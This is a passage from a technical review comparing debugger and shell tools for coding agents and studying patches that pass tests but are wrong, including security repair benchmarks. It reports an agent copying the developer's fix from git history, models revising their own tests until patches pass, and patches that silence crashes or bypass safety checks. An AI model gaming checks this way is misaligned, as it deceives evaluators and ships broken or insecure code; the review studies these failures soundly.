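3. A simple shell agent called mini-SWE-agent receives these records, checks them against the code and writes the patch. Before submitting, it checks that the patch covers every requirement.

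The system rejects any diagnosis that the debugging agent reaches without running something. This stops the agent from presenting a guess based on the source code as a runtime finding. But the agent can meet this rule without using `pdb`, because it also has a shell and the output of an ordinary test run counts as evidence.

With five models, SWE-Doctor solved an average of 75.7% of 436 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for mini-SWE-agent alone. The gap was much wider on 107 harder Python bugs from SWE-Bench Pro, where SWE-Doctor solved 59.4% and mini-SWE-agent 50.5%. SWE-Doctor cost nearly twice as much per issue as mini-SWE-agent on the first set but about a quarter more on the second ($0.64 against $0.52), so extra spending is unlikely to explain the larger gain on the harder bugs.

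Guo and colleagues tested the diagnosis step separately on 50 of the harder bugs, using GPT-5.4-mini. The full system solved 28, the version without diagnosis 24, and mini-SWE-agent 22. Nearly all of the diagnosis step's benefit came from bugs where the generated test was faulty and would have failed even on a correct patch. An agent may still learn where the bug is by studying the run in these cases, but trying to make the test pass will lead it to a wrong fix.

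A difference of four bugs is small, but SWE-Doctor's larger advantage over mini-SWE-agent persisted when Guo and colleagues ran both systems five times on 50 bugs. SWE-Doctor averaged 54.0% and mini-SWE-agent 42.4%, and each varied by only about two points between runs. This is good evidence for the system as a whole but weaker evidence for the debugger, because nobody tested a diagnosing agent that had only a shell.

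### A debugger instead of a shell

*Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) isolated the effect of a debugger by comparing two agents with the same model, instructions, limits, and tools for searching, editing and running tests. One agent also had a shell, while the other instead had `pdb` and a restricted way to run Python scripts for setup.

Both agents could see and run the failing tests, which SWE-bench normally hides. Each attempt could last ten rounds of up to 50 steps, with a summary carried over from one round to the next. The debugger agent had an edit lock in every round because in early trials it had kept editing files without ever inspecting the running program.

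Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee ran both agents three times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with two open-weight models. They also tested a third agent that had both the shell and the debugger, without the lock.

| Attempts | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| One with a shell | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| One with a debugger | 49.6% | 40.3% |
| One with both tools | 58.1% | 57.9% |
| Two with a shell | 62.7% | 64.7% |
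| Two with a debugger | 55.9% | 47.8% |
| One with a shell, one with a debugger | 60.3% | 60.0% |

The rows for two attempts count a task as solved if either attempt succeeds. Removing the shell lowered the score by 7 points with Nemotron and 16 with GPT-OSS, while adding a debugger to the shell raised it by just over one point. Runs of the same shell agent varied by about a point, so that gain may be due to chance. With GPT-OSS, the debugger agent used roughly twice as many tokens for each task it solved.

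A shell also gives an agent access to things it shouldn't see. In an early run, Nemotron searched the project's version history with `git`, found the developer's fix and applied it. The researchers then removed that history from every copy of the project and added a check on `git` commands.

### How one run made the debugger look special

A weaker tool can still be useful if it fixes bugs that the stronger one misses. To test this, Magnuson and colleagues needed to compare one attempt with each tool against two attempts with the same tool.

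Suppose the shell agent solves a task in one of its three runs, and the debugger agent solves it in two of three. There are nine ways to pair a shell run with a debugger run:

| | Debugger run 1 (solved) | Debugger run 2 (solved) | Debugger run 3 (failed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell run 1 (solved) | solved | solved | solved |
| Shell run 2 (failed) | solved | solved | failed |
| Shell run 3 (failed) | solved | solved | failed |

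Seven of the nine pairs solve the task, so the estimate for a mixed pair is 78%. If the shell agent succeeds in s of its three runs and the debugger agent in d, the general formula is:

1 − (3 − s)(3 − d) / 9

For two shell runs, there are only three possible pairs, because a run can't be paired with itself. One of those pairs contains both failures, so the estimate is 2/3, or 67%. On this task, the mixed pair does better.

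Three runs give only a rough estimate for a single task, but the errors tend to cancel out over 500 tasks. Two shell runs beat one run from each agent by 2.4 points with Nemotron and 4.7 with GPT-OSS. If the two agents were interchangeable, the two kinds of pair would come out about equal on average.

A bug that a debugger run fixes and a single shell run misses did not necessarily need a debugger, because the same shell agent can solve different tasks from one run to the next. With Nemotron, a debugger run solved on average about 18 tasks that a given shell run had missed, but a second shell run solved about 30 that the first had missed. With GPT-OSS, the figures were about 17 and 40.

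The researchers had seen this problem in their own pilot study, where they ran each setup once. With Nemotron, the debugger agent solved 57.0% of tasks and the shell agent solved 55.6%, and every setup solved a few tasks that no other did. In the main study, the shell agent did better. Chance probably doesn't fully explain the reversal, because the debugger agent's later runs averaged 49.6% and varied by only 1.4 points. Its setup may also have changed.

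InspectCoder reports 33 bugs that only its system fixed. As Magnuson and colleagues point out, that count came from one run per system, so the other systems might have fixed some of those bugs on another try.

A debugger may still suit some bugs, despite the mixed pair's lower score. The debugger agent was weaker overall, but it could have been better on a few tasks. Magnuson and colleagues looked for an advantage among bugs with larger fixes and found no clear trend. Only 22 of the 500 fixes touched three or more files, too few to tell whether a debugger helps with them.

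### How the results fit together

The experiments disagree much less once we look at what each agent had before it got a debugger:

| Study | What the comparison agent had | What changed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | File viewing, edits and tests, but no shell | Debugger added | −2 for GPT-4o, +11 to +20 for three reasoning models |
| Wang and colleagues | A debugger imagined by the model | Real debugger, behind a software layer | +9 |
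| Garg and Huang | A shell | Debugging subagent and edit lock added | +10 to +13 |
| Guo and colleagues | A shell | Extra tests and a diagnosing agent added | +2 and +9 on two benchmarks |
| Magnuson and colleagues | A shell | Debugger replaced the shell | −7 and −16 |
| Magnuson and colleagues | A shell | Debugger added to the shell | +1 |

A debugger helps an agent that otherwise has few ways to run code. An agent with a shell can already get most of the same evidence, and giving it debugger commands directly has added little. The larger gains over shell agents came from systems that also added a second agent, made the agent investigate before editing, or wrote more tests.

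Even those gains may not carry over to other models. Magnuson and colleagues' pilot included two setups modelled on Debug2Fix, and neither beat the plain shell agent with either model. The pilot used only one run per setup, on Python tasks instead of Java, so it doesn't refute Garg and Huang's result, but it is a reason to try to replicate that result.

Training may matter more than any of this. Models have probably seen far more shell commands than debugger sessions. NVIDIA also lists SWE-bench Verified among the sources for Nemotron's agent training. In *SWE-PDB* (2026), Liu, Hu and Xia trained models to use the debugger. Magnuson and colleagues report that the untrained models in that study rarely used commands that inspect the running program, and that training substantially improved both debugger use and repairs. The low scores for debugger-only agents may therefore be partly due to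 a lack of training with the debugger.

### Bugs that are hard to run again

Nearly all of these experiments used bugs that a test can reproduce on demand. That favours the shell, because an agent that printed the wrong value can add another print statement and run the test again.

Suppose instead that a server stops responding after six hours. An agent that relies on print statements might have to wait another six hours to see each new value. With a debugger, it could attach to the stuck process and see what each thread was waiting for. A debugger could help much more here, but none of these studies tested such failures. Magnuson and colleagues acknowledge that SWE-bench Verified may contain too few failures that depend on a program's accumulated state.

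Bugs that depend on the timing of several threads are nearly as neglected. Debug-gym includes some in a set of ten small programs averaging 40 lines. o1-preview solved all ten in every run, with or without the debugger. It isn't obvious which tool would do better in a larger system. Stopping one thread at a breakpoint changes the timing far more than printing a value does, so the debugger could easily make the bug disappear.

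## Do traces reduce the number of patches that pass the tests but are wrong?

DebugRepair's precision, the share of its passing patches that are correct, was almost the same with and without traces. Of the Java systems built around traces, it is the only one that has published the numbers of both passing and correct patches with and without them, which are needed to tell whether traces raise precision.

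### How often a passing patch is wrong

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined 877 patches that three coding agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark had counted all of them as correct, but it runs only the test files that the developer changed along with the fix. When the researchers ran the project's other tests too, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developer's fix passed.

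They then built a tool called PatchDiff, which writes tests that pass with one patch and fail with another. It found a test that distinguished the agent's patch from the developer's fix for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). But a patch can behave differently without being wrong. The researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't determine whether the other 51 were correct, and they say some of the benchmark's issue descriptions are too vague.

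They estimate that about 11% of the passing patches were wrong. This counts 22/77 of the 260 patches, or about 74, plus 23 that PatchDiff missed but that failed a developer's test. If all 51 uncertain patches were also wrong, the estimate would be about 31%.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but with the setting `evaluate=False` it also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2). The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever that setting was on, so SymPy accepted ordinary points again but also accepted imaginary ones. Patch B in the February example has the same kind of mistake, since it fixes 1900 but breaks 2000. Half of the 22 wrong patches broke something unrelated to the issue in this way, and six fixed only part of the problem, as patch A does.

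*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for the same benchmark and found 26 tasks whose original tests were too weak. On those tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. One task was to make the plotting library seaborn ignore missing data when fitting a curve. The original test had missing values in both the x and y lists. One agent's patch removed them from each list separately, so it passed that test but raised an error when only one list had missing values.

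The script that reads the benchmark's test logs also had a bug. When a test's name and its result were on different lines, the script recorded the wrong name. Fixing this exposed 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had passed.

The agents in both studies are from early 2025 or before, so current agents may do better. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* covers newer models, including GPT-5, on 832 Defects4J bugs, and reports faults in 72.7% of 812 repairs checked by hand. The sample includes patches that failed the tests or didn't compile, so this figure is not the share of passing patches that are wrong. In 45.9% of the faulty repairs, the model had misidentified the cause of the bug, and in another 18.5% it had chosen the wrong way to fix it.

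### Revising a patch until it passes

Most bug reports don't come with a test, so many coding agents write their own. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an agent can rely on such a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a patch and a test for each of 449 Python tasks. In 229 cases the patch passed the test, but 50 of those patches (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of the 176 patches that passed their test (33.0%) failed the hidden tests.

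That left 220 tasks on which Claude's patch failed Claude's test. For these, a repair loop gave Claude the patch, the test and the logs from running it, and let Claude change either the patch or the test, up to 15 times. This produced 22 more passing patches, of which 14 (64%) were wrong, compared with 22% of the patches that passed immediately. For GPT-4o, 59% of the patches that passed only after revision were wrong.

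The tasks that needed revision were likely harder, so revision probably didn't cause the whole difference. But it clearly brought little benefit. One of Claude's eight successes had already been correct before the loop changed the patch, and two other tasks went from solved to unsolved, so the net gain was five tasks.

One of the failures was in Django's admin site, which should have shown the value `{"foo": "bar"}` with double quotes. The revised patch converted the value to JSON text and displayed an empty placeholder if the conversion failed. It passed Claude's test, which used only `{"foo": "bar"}`. The hidden test also included a value that JSON can't represent, which the page should still have shown.

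Ahmed and colleagues hid the test from the model and told it only whether the patch had passed. Claude then produced 18 passing patches, 13 of them wrong. When they also removed other hints, such as the suspected faulty line, it produced 14 passing patches, 8 of them wrong. Hiding information mostly reduced the number of passing patches rather than the share that were wrong.

Revealing the benchmark's real tests worked much better. Of the 223 Claude patches that passed those tests, only 13 (5.8%) broke something the regression tests checked. For GPT-4o, it was 22 of 194 (11.3%). Better tests therefore made a large difference, but a trace can't provide better tests.

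### Is overfitting less serious than people feared?

Campos and colleagues cite a study of 11 repair tools in which tools based on language models overfitted less than older ones. In the same study, the number of patches that passed the tests closely tracked the number that human readers judged correct.

Published counts for Defects4J support both points. This table is sorted by the number of bugs with a passing patch:

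| System | Built around traces? | Model | Passing | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceRepair | yes | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 452 | 392 | 87% |
| ReinFix | no | GPT-4o | 397 | 291 | 73% |
| ReinFix | no | GPT-3.5 | 299 | 241 | 81% |
| DebugRepair | yes | GPT-3.5 | 283 | 224 | 79% |
| TraceRepair | yes | GPT-3.5 | 264 | 224 | 85% |
| RepairAgent | no | GPT-3.5 | 186 | 164 | 88% |
| AdverIntent-Agent | no | GPT-4 | 180 | 141 | 78% |

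Sorting the systems by correct patches would give the same order, apart from one tie, so counting passing patches works well for ranking them. All of them are far more precise than GenProg was.

A developer reviewing a single patch still faces the risk that it passes the tests but is wrong. Of the bugs with at least one passing patch, between 12% and 27% had no correct one. Correcting the results can also change the ranking of systems with similar scores. When Yu and colleagues did this for SWE-bench Verified, 24.4% of the leaderboard entries changed position.

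Tests can also reject correct patches, which makes overfitting look more common than it is. OpenAI's review found such tests in SWE-bench Verified. Ahmed and colleagues counted a patch as overfitting if it passed the model's test and failed the benchmark's, so some of the 50 patches they counted may have been correct.

### Do systems with traces have higher precision?

The table doesn't show clearly whether traces reduce the number of wrong patches that pass the tests. With GPT-3.5, TraceRepair's precision is four points above ReinFix's and three points below RepairAgent's. Neither gap is strong evidence, because different teams judged the patches and perhaps one label in ten is open to dispute.

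RepairAgent's lead comes from the older part of Defects4J, where Wu and colleagues list 90 of its 94 passing patches as correct (96%), compared with 110 of 134 for TraceRepair (82%). On the newer part, TraceRepair is ahead, at 88% to 80%. In four of the six older projects, every passing RepairAgent patch counts as correct, perhaps because its team judged patches more leniently.

With a stronger model, a smaller share of ReinFix's passing patches were correct. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o gave it passing patches for 98 more bugs but correct ones for only 50 more. TraceRepair improved much more with the switch from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3.2, which gave it passing patches for 188 more bugs and correct ones for 168 more. The traces could have helped, but so could fixes that DeepSeek-V3.2 had memorized, which are correct by definition. TraceRepair's ablation might have settled this, but it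 reports only the number of correct fixes, not the number of passing patches.

Knowing where the bug is may matter more for precision than having a trace. The systems in the table were told the location of the bug. Huang and colleagues also ran DynaFix with an ordinary fault localization tool instead, on the older part of Defects4J:

| System | Passing | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaFix (uses traces) | 123 | 68 | 55% |
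| GiantRepair | 111 | 64 | 58% |
| Tare | 95 | 57 | 60% |
| Recoder | 94 | 51 | 54% |
| TBar | 61 | 31 | 51% |
| SimFix | 40 | 27 | 68% |
| Hanabi | 21 | 17 | 81% |

DynaFix fixed the most bugs, but almost half of its passing patches were wrong. Four of the six other systems were more precise, meaning that a larger share of their passing patches were correct. The two most precise systems also produced by far the fewest passing patches. A system can raise its precision by attempting only the bugs it is likely to fix.

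Without the right location, a system may patch the place where the failure shows up instead of the place that caused it. TBar, an older template-based system, is listed elsewhere with 68 correct patches out of 95 (72%) when given the location. Its precision here is 51%, although the two sets of bugs may differ.

### The one direct comparison

DebugRepair's ablation counts passing patches as well as correct ones. Wu and colleagues ran each version on Defects4J with GPT-3.5:

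| Version | Bugs with a passing patch | Bugs with a correct patch | Passing but wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 204 | 142 | 62 | 70% |
| Full system | 283 | 224 | 59 | 79% |
| Without traces | 213 | 165 | 48 | 77% |
| Without shortened tests | 215 | 164 | 51 | 76% |
| Without extra variants | 283 | 173 | 110 | 61% |

With traces, the system produced passing patches for 70 more bugs. It had correct patches for 59 more bugs, but the number of bugs with only wrong passing patches also rose, from 48 to 59. Precision rose slightly, from 77.5% to 79.2%, and that difference would have disappeared if the human readers had marked four more bugs as correctly fixed in the version without traces.

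The extra variants had a much larger effect. After finding a passing patch, DebugRepair prompts the model for up to eight other versions that implement similar logic differently. It tests these and returns all that pass. Without this step, the same 283 bugs had passing patches, but only 173 had correct ones. So for at least 51 bugs, the first passing patch was wrong and one of the variants was right.

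The whole system also raised precision by 6 to 14 points with four other models. Precision rose from 63% to 76% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 76% to 82% for DeepSeek-V3. These gains may not come mainly from the traces, because GPT-3.5 kept most of its gain without the traces but none of it without the variants.

Someone still has to pick the right patch from the set the system returns. A developer who always took the first passing patch would get a correct one for 61% of the bugs. We don't know what that figure would be without traces, because no version of the system left out both the traces and the variants.

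It makes sense that precision hardly moved, because DebugRepair, like TraceRepair, doesn't use traces to reject a patch that passes.

The TraceRepair paper (Wu and colleagues) even argues that traces can lead to overfitting, because a single model that reads a trace may commit to one explanation too early and write a patch that fits the trace and the tests only by coincidence. The debate between model instances is meant to prevent this, but the paper doesn't report how many wrong patches it prevented.

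### A wrong diagnosis can still give the right answer

DebugRepair's main example of an overfitting patch is Chart-24, a bug in a charting library. A method turns a number into a shade of grey. It first limits the number to an allowed range and stores the result in `v`, but then uses the original `value` by mistake. In simplified form:

```java
double v = Math.max(value, lower);
v = Math.min(v, upper);
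int g = (int) ((value - lower) / (upper - lower) * 255);   // should be v - lower
return new Color(g, g, g);
```

With a range from 0 to 1 and a value of −0.5, `g` comes to −127. Java's `Color` accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the program crashes. The error message reports an invalid colour, and a model that sees only this message limits `g` itself just before the program creates the colour. Wu and colleagues call this patch plausible but incorrect, because it hides the symptom and leaves the wrong variable in the calculation. A trace shows `v` at 0.0 next to `g` at −127, which makes clear that the calculation didn't use `v`.

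The trace does lead to a better diagnosis. But if the patch limits `g` to the range from 0 to 255, it is hard to see what is incorrect about its behaviour:

| Value | Faulty code | Developer's fix | `g` limited to 0–255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −127 (crash) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| 1.5 | 382 (crash) | 255 | 255 |

The two fixes agree for every other value too. The formula rises steadily from 0 at the lower end of the range to 255 at the upper end. Any value below the range gives a negative `g`, which the patch raises to 0, and any value above it gives at least 255, which the patch cuts to 255. The developer's fix gives the same results by limiting the value first. The patch would be wrong only if it limited `g` differently. For example, if it only stopped `g` from going below 0, the program would still crash at 1.5.

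A patch is usually considered correct if it behaves like the developer's fix. The version limited to 0–255 meets this definition because it produces the same shades of grey. It is still worse code, because it computes `v` and never uses it, which could mislead the next programmer who changes the method. A reviewer would be right to ask for a cleaner fix.

By contrast, a model could diagnose the failure for 1900 correctly and still write patch A in the February example. A trace of the failing run can show that a diagnosis is wrong, but not that the patch is wrong for other inputs.

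The distinction also affects the precision figures. If human readers reject patches like the one for Chart-24, systems without traces will look less precise even when their patches work. Readers can also be lenient. In the tar archive bug that DynaFix fixed, the developer's patch raises an error with the message "Error detected parsing the header", while DynaFix's patch uses "Invalid tar header encountered". Huang and colleagues count the patch as correct, which seems reasonable, although it would fail a test that compared the messages.

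### Using traces to judge a patch that passes

A system could also use traces to decide whether to accept a patch that has passed the tests. The best-known early attempt is PATCH-SIM. Xiong and colleagues built this filter on the idea that a correct patch should change failing runs a lot and passing runs very little. On 139 patches from older repair systems, it rejected 56.3% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones.

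If it did equally well on TraceRepair's patches with GPT-3.5, it would remove about 22 of the 40 wrong ones and raise precision from 85% to about 93%. That is probably too optimistic, because language models tend to write something closer to the real fix than early systems did. Those systems often made a test pass by deleting the feature it tested, which changes a run drastically. In the sample Wang and colleagues examined, the most common reason for a difference in behaviour (46.8%) was that the agent and the developer had made the same change in slightly different ways.

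The SymPy patch would be a hard case for such a filter. With `evaluate=False`, the faulty program raised the same error for the ordinary point (1, 2) and for an imaginary one. The patch removed the error in both cases, but this was right only for the ordinary point. The faulty program's runs for the two points look alike, as do the faulty February function's runs for 2000 and 2100.

PatchDiff uses traces in another way, to decide what to test. Suppose a project's test calls a function `calendar_page`, which calls `february`, and two patches change `february` differently. PatchDiff would work as follows:

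1. It runs the project's tests with each patch and records the chain of calls from each test to the changed function. Here the chain is the test, `calendar_page`, `february`.
2. It picks the first function in the chain that isn't part of a test, in this case `calendar_page`. Developers call this function directly in their tests, so they probably have clear expectations about what it should return.
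3. It gives a language model both patches, the chain of calls and the code of the functions in it, and asks for a test of `calendar_page` that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
4. It runs each new test 20 times with each patch and discards any that give unreliable results.

If there are many possible functions, PatchDiff chooses up to ten with the shortest chains, because the model can more easily infer how a change in one function affects another when there is little code between them. The model was GPT-4o mini, which was small and cheap even at the time.

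PatchDiff found a distinguishing test for 56 of 133 patches, while two general test generators found none. This is weak evidence for the value of the call traces, because one of the two generators produced tests for only 3 of the patches and the other for 40. UTBoost records no calls and instead has a model read the code to choose where to add tests, and it also found many wrong patches.

Both tools need the developer's fix, which doesn't exist yet for a new bug. But the same method could find an input on which two candidate patches differ, and a developer could then say which result is right.

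A record of which lines ran can also show how well the tests cover a patch. Ahmed and colleagues found that the model's own tests ran an average of 95% of the changed lines in correct patches and 90% in overfitted ones. That difference is too small to justify rejecting patches for low coverage. Flagging changed lines that no test has run would still be sensible, and it would take almost no extra work.

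Traces can also be used to check whether a model understands the program it has just changed. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, researchers asked models to predict which lines the failing tests would run before and after the patch, then compared the predictions with the lines that ran. Models that predicted more accurately tended to write successful patches, but a patch sometimes passed despite wrong predictions or failed despite accurate ones. The researchers suggest treating inaccurate predictions as one sign that a patch is unreliable, not as proof.

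This could catch a model that got a patch to pass without understanding why the program failed. It would be much less likely to catch patch A, because a model can predict every line that runs for 1900 without considering 2100.

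## Is a security fix sound once the original attack stops working?

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. Fuzzing finds many of them by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs until one makes it crash. A repair system then gets the source code, the crashing input and a report of the crash. The usual way to check a patch is to rebuild the program and replay that input. If the program no longer crashes, the patch passes.

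Rerunning the original attack is a single test, and it doesn't specify what the program should do instead of crashing. An overfitting patch is also more dangerous here than in ordinary repair, because attackers search for the untested cases that users would only run into by accident.

### A check in the wrong place

Suppose a C program copies names from a line of text onto badges that hold eight letters. An earlier step rejects longer names. `start` is the position of a name's first letter, and `end` is the position of the comma after the name.

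```c
int name_length(int start, int end) {
    return end - start + 1;              // should be end - start
}

void fill_badge(char badge[8], const char *text, int start, int end) {
    int n = name_length(start, end);
    if (n > 8) return;                   // the patch
    memcpy(badge, text + start, n);
}
```

For the text `Alice,Benjamin,` the program works out that Benjamin has nine letters, and without the patch it writes one character past the end of the badge. The patch prevents that, but the length is still wrong. Another function copies names into a list in the same way:

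| | Right result | Faulty program | Check added in `fill_badge` | Length corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge for Benjamin | `Benjamin` | writes past the end | empty badge | `Benjamin` |
| Badge for Alice | `Alice` | `Alice,` | `Alice,` | `Alice` |
| List entry for Benjamin | `Benjamin` | writes past the end | writes past the end | `Benjamin` |

Replaying the original input tests only the first row and counts an empty badge as a success, so the patch passes even though the list still has the flaw and Benjamin has no badge.

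Team Atlanta, which won a US government contest for automated security repair, gives the cruder example of wrapping a Java program's entry points in code that catches every exception. When a patch blocks the replayed attack, the team calls it only "likely correct". *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes such checks as "complete but not sound", meaning that good patches pass them but bad ones can too.

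### Stronger ways to check a patch

Writing one character past the end of a badge may change whatever is stored next to it without crashing the program. Developers therefore build the program with a memory-error detector, or sanitizer, which checks memory accesses during the run and stops the program at the first bad one.

A detector catches only certain kinds of error. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest that Team Atlanta won, describes an integer overflow that the usual memory detector doesn't report. Only one of the seven finalists handled it. Another bug crashed the program only on the second run. Someone who replayed the input only once, or with the wrong detector, could approve a patch that had changed nothing.

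Renewed fuzzing runs the patched program on many new inputs with a detector switched on. Nobody has to supply the correct outputs, because writing outside the badge is wrong whatever the program is for. Fuzzing could find the flaw in the list if some inputs produce a list, but it wouldn't detect the empty badge. *PatchBench* (2026) points out that ordinary fuzzing tries to reach as much code as possible and doesn't concentrate on the flaw the patch was meant to fix.

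*P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that, whenever a patch passes, looks for another input that triggers the same vulnerability. It adds any it finds to the checks that the next patch must pass. In tests on 101 real vulnerabilities, the system found an input that got past an already accepted patch in 41% of runs. Coverage on security checks that were held back from the repair was 0.847 with this method, compared with 0.781 when each flaw was repaired only once.

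Functional tests catch the empty badge only if one of them makes a badge for an eight-letter name. The existing tests probably don't, or the developers would have found the bug sooner. The new tests that developers often write along with a fix are more useful because, according to *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), they check whether the program behaves as intended on inputs close to the bug.

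State comparison, the most direct use of recorded values, runs the patched program and a version with the developer's own fix on the same inputs and compares their variables. For Benjamin, the badge would be full in one version and empty in the other.

### From 73 patches to 5

Meta (2025) combined several of these checks in AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. Meta tested several models on 113 of the simpler ones, where the cause lies within one function. The models could retry until the patched program built and the original attack no longer worked when replayed. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes and compared its state with that of the program with the developer's fix.

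The models produced patches that survived replay for about 60% of the bugs, but only 5% to 11% of the bugs had a patch that passed every check. For Llama 4 Maverick, security experts also read the 44 patches that survived fuzzing:

| Check | Patches remaining |
|---|---|
| Builds and survives replay | 73 |
| Survives ten minutes of fuzzing | 44 |
| Matches the state under the developer's fix | 12 |
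| Judged correct by experts | 5 |

State comparison rejected 32 of the 39 patches that the experts considered wrong and none of the five they considered right. Correct patches made up 11% of the original set and 42% of the remaining patches. This is good evidence that recorded values can help reject wrong patches, although five correct patches are too few to show how often the method rejects good ones.

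The comparison works like this:

1. It finds the chains of calls that lead to the functions changed by each patch.
2. It finds the lowest function that the chains have in common.
3. It compares the arguments, return values and local variables in the function above that one.
4. It runs each input three times and ignores values that vary between runs.

If the developer corrected `name_length` and the model changed `fill_badge`, both chains would go through `fill_badge`. The comparison would happen in the function that called `fill_badge`, where the badge is either full or empty. Comparing the length could reject a good patch that left `name_length` alone and subtracted one wherever the program uses its result.

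*PatchBench* argues that two programs can behave alike and still differ in their intermediate values, so it checks the program's outputs on many harmless inputs and runs the project's own tests.

Meta's method can also miss differences. If both versions time out, it counts them as matching. For some bugs, the crashing input never reached the breakpoints in the developer's version, so there was nothing to compare.

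A newly discovered flaw has no developer's fix to compare with, and an existing fix may be faulty. *SoK* (2025), a survey of vulnerability repair, cites a finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% not fully fixing the flaw and 5% introducing a new one. Comparing the patched program with the faulty one instead could reject the correct patch, as in the February example. Here, the comparison would flag the removal of the comma from Alice's badge as an error.

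Some of Meta's models stopped the crash by changing or removing code without fixing the cause. They did this more often when asked to retry in the same conversation. Ahmed and colleagues similarly found that patches revised until they passed a test were often wrong.

The failure rates probably don't apply to current systems. The models are old, and Meta's simple patch generator could change only functions named in the crash report, which may not include the one at fault.

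### Tests written for the real fix

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, used a stricter basic check that required each patch to withstand a replay of the original attack and also pass the project's existing tests. Their benchmark, PVBench, has 209 vulnerabilities from 20 open-source projects, including the PHP and Python interpreters. They ran three repair systems, each with two models, five times per vulnerability.

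Of the 6,270 attempts, 2,952 produced a patch that passed the basic check. The researchers then ran the tests developers had written for the real fix, and 1,250 of those patches (42.3%) failed. The failure rate ranged from 32% to 50% across the six combinations of system and model.

Developers often write these tests by running the fixed program on the input that used to crash it and recording its output, the values its functions return, or the errors it raises. The new test therefore runs much the same input, but also checks for an expected result.

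A bug in PHP's `range` function made it crash on some mixtures of numbers and text. In the developer's test, the function has to count down from the number 9.9 to the text `'0'` and return ten numbers. One repair system added a check just before the crash that raised an error unless both arguments were text. The patch stopped the crash and passed PHP's roughly 18,700 existing tests, but it broke a use of `range` that PHP's documentation allows.

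Yu and colleagues (not the team behind UTBoost) sorted the 1,250 failures by cause:

| Cause | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed the right function but broke documented behaviour | 680 (54%) |
| Changed a different function from the developer's fix | 515 (41%) |
| Poor coding practice | 55 (4%) |

So the 42% is not the share of patches that left a program open to attack, because it also counts patches like the PHP one, which closed the hole but damaged the function. A test that demands a particular error message could also reject a reasonable patch, as hidden tests sometimes do in ordinary repair.

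The developers' tests also missed some bad patches. When the researchers read the 1,702 patches that passed everything, they found 172 (10%) that bypassed a safety check without fixing the cause, for example by allocating far too much memory or deleting the check. Counting these as wrong brings the total number of bad patches to 1,422 of 2,952, or 48%.

Patches for null pointers and overflows of fixed-size buffers like the badge had high failure rates. Yu and colleagues suggest that models add a standard guard without looking for the cause because the remedies for these bugs are so well known. For 28% of the vulnerabilities, every patch that passed the basic check failed the developers' tests. Asking for more patches and choosing one that passes the basic check would probably not have helped much with those vulnerabilities.

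### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored patches

Team Atlanta won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems had about 143 hours to find and patch vulnerabilities in 53 projects without human help.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) required a patch to build, pass the functional tests and stop every known input that triggered the vulnerability. The organisers pooled these inputs from all the teams and added their own. A patch that blocked only the input its own system had found could therefore fail on an input from another team. The rules also banned unrealistic patches. For instance, if a program freed the same memory twice, a team could not fix it by making the program never free any memory.

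A patch earned up to six points and a discovery up to two, with both values falling to half by the deadline. DARPA then multiplied the score for each challenge by an accuracy factor:

1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the team's submissions that counted as accurate. If half were accurate, the factor was 0.94, so the team lost only 6% of its points. That seems lenient, since a developer would have to read the bad patches as well as the good ones. Patches that built but failed the functional tests didn't count against accuracy, because DARPA considered it normal to revise a patch after such a failure.

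Accuracy still affected the result. Theori finished third, but would have come second without its 16.3-point penalty. By Zhang and colleagues' count, 83.8% of Team Atlanta's patches were accurate, compared with 31.7% of Theori's and 23.3% of Fuzzing Brain's. Shellphish reached 100%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to strict filtering that included five minutes of fuzzing after each patch. Fuzzing Brain also fuzzed its patches, so this step alone didn't ensure accuracy. Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's low figures come mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges, and some of those submissions were probably duplicates.

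Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler agents on 63 of the contest's vulnerabilities, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One was Claude Code, a general coding agent, and the other was a small agent built for security patches. Two reviewers checked the patches that passed all the automatic checks. The results are close to those from PVBench:

| Study | Basic check | Stronger check | Failed the stronger check |
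|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Build and replay | Fuzzing and state comparison | 61 of 73 (84%) |
| Yu and colleagues | Replay and existing tests | Developers' new tests | 1,250 of 2,952 (42%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code | Build, replay and functional tests | Human review | 20 of 53 (38%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, small agent | Build, replay and functional tests | Human review | 26 of 57 (46%) |

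The last two rows count vulnerabilities rather than runs, because each agent attempted every vulnerability three times. Meta's rate is probably so much higher because its basic check included no functional tests.

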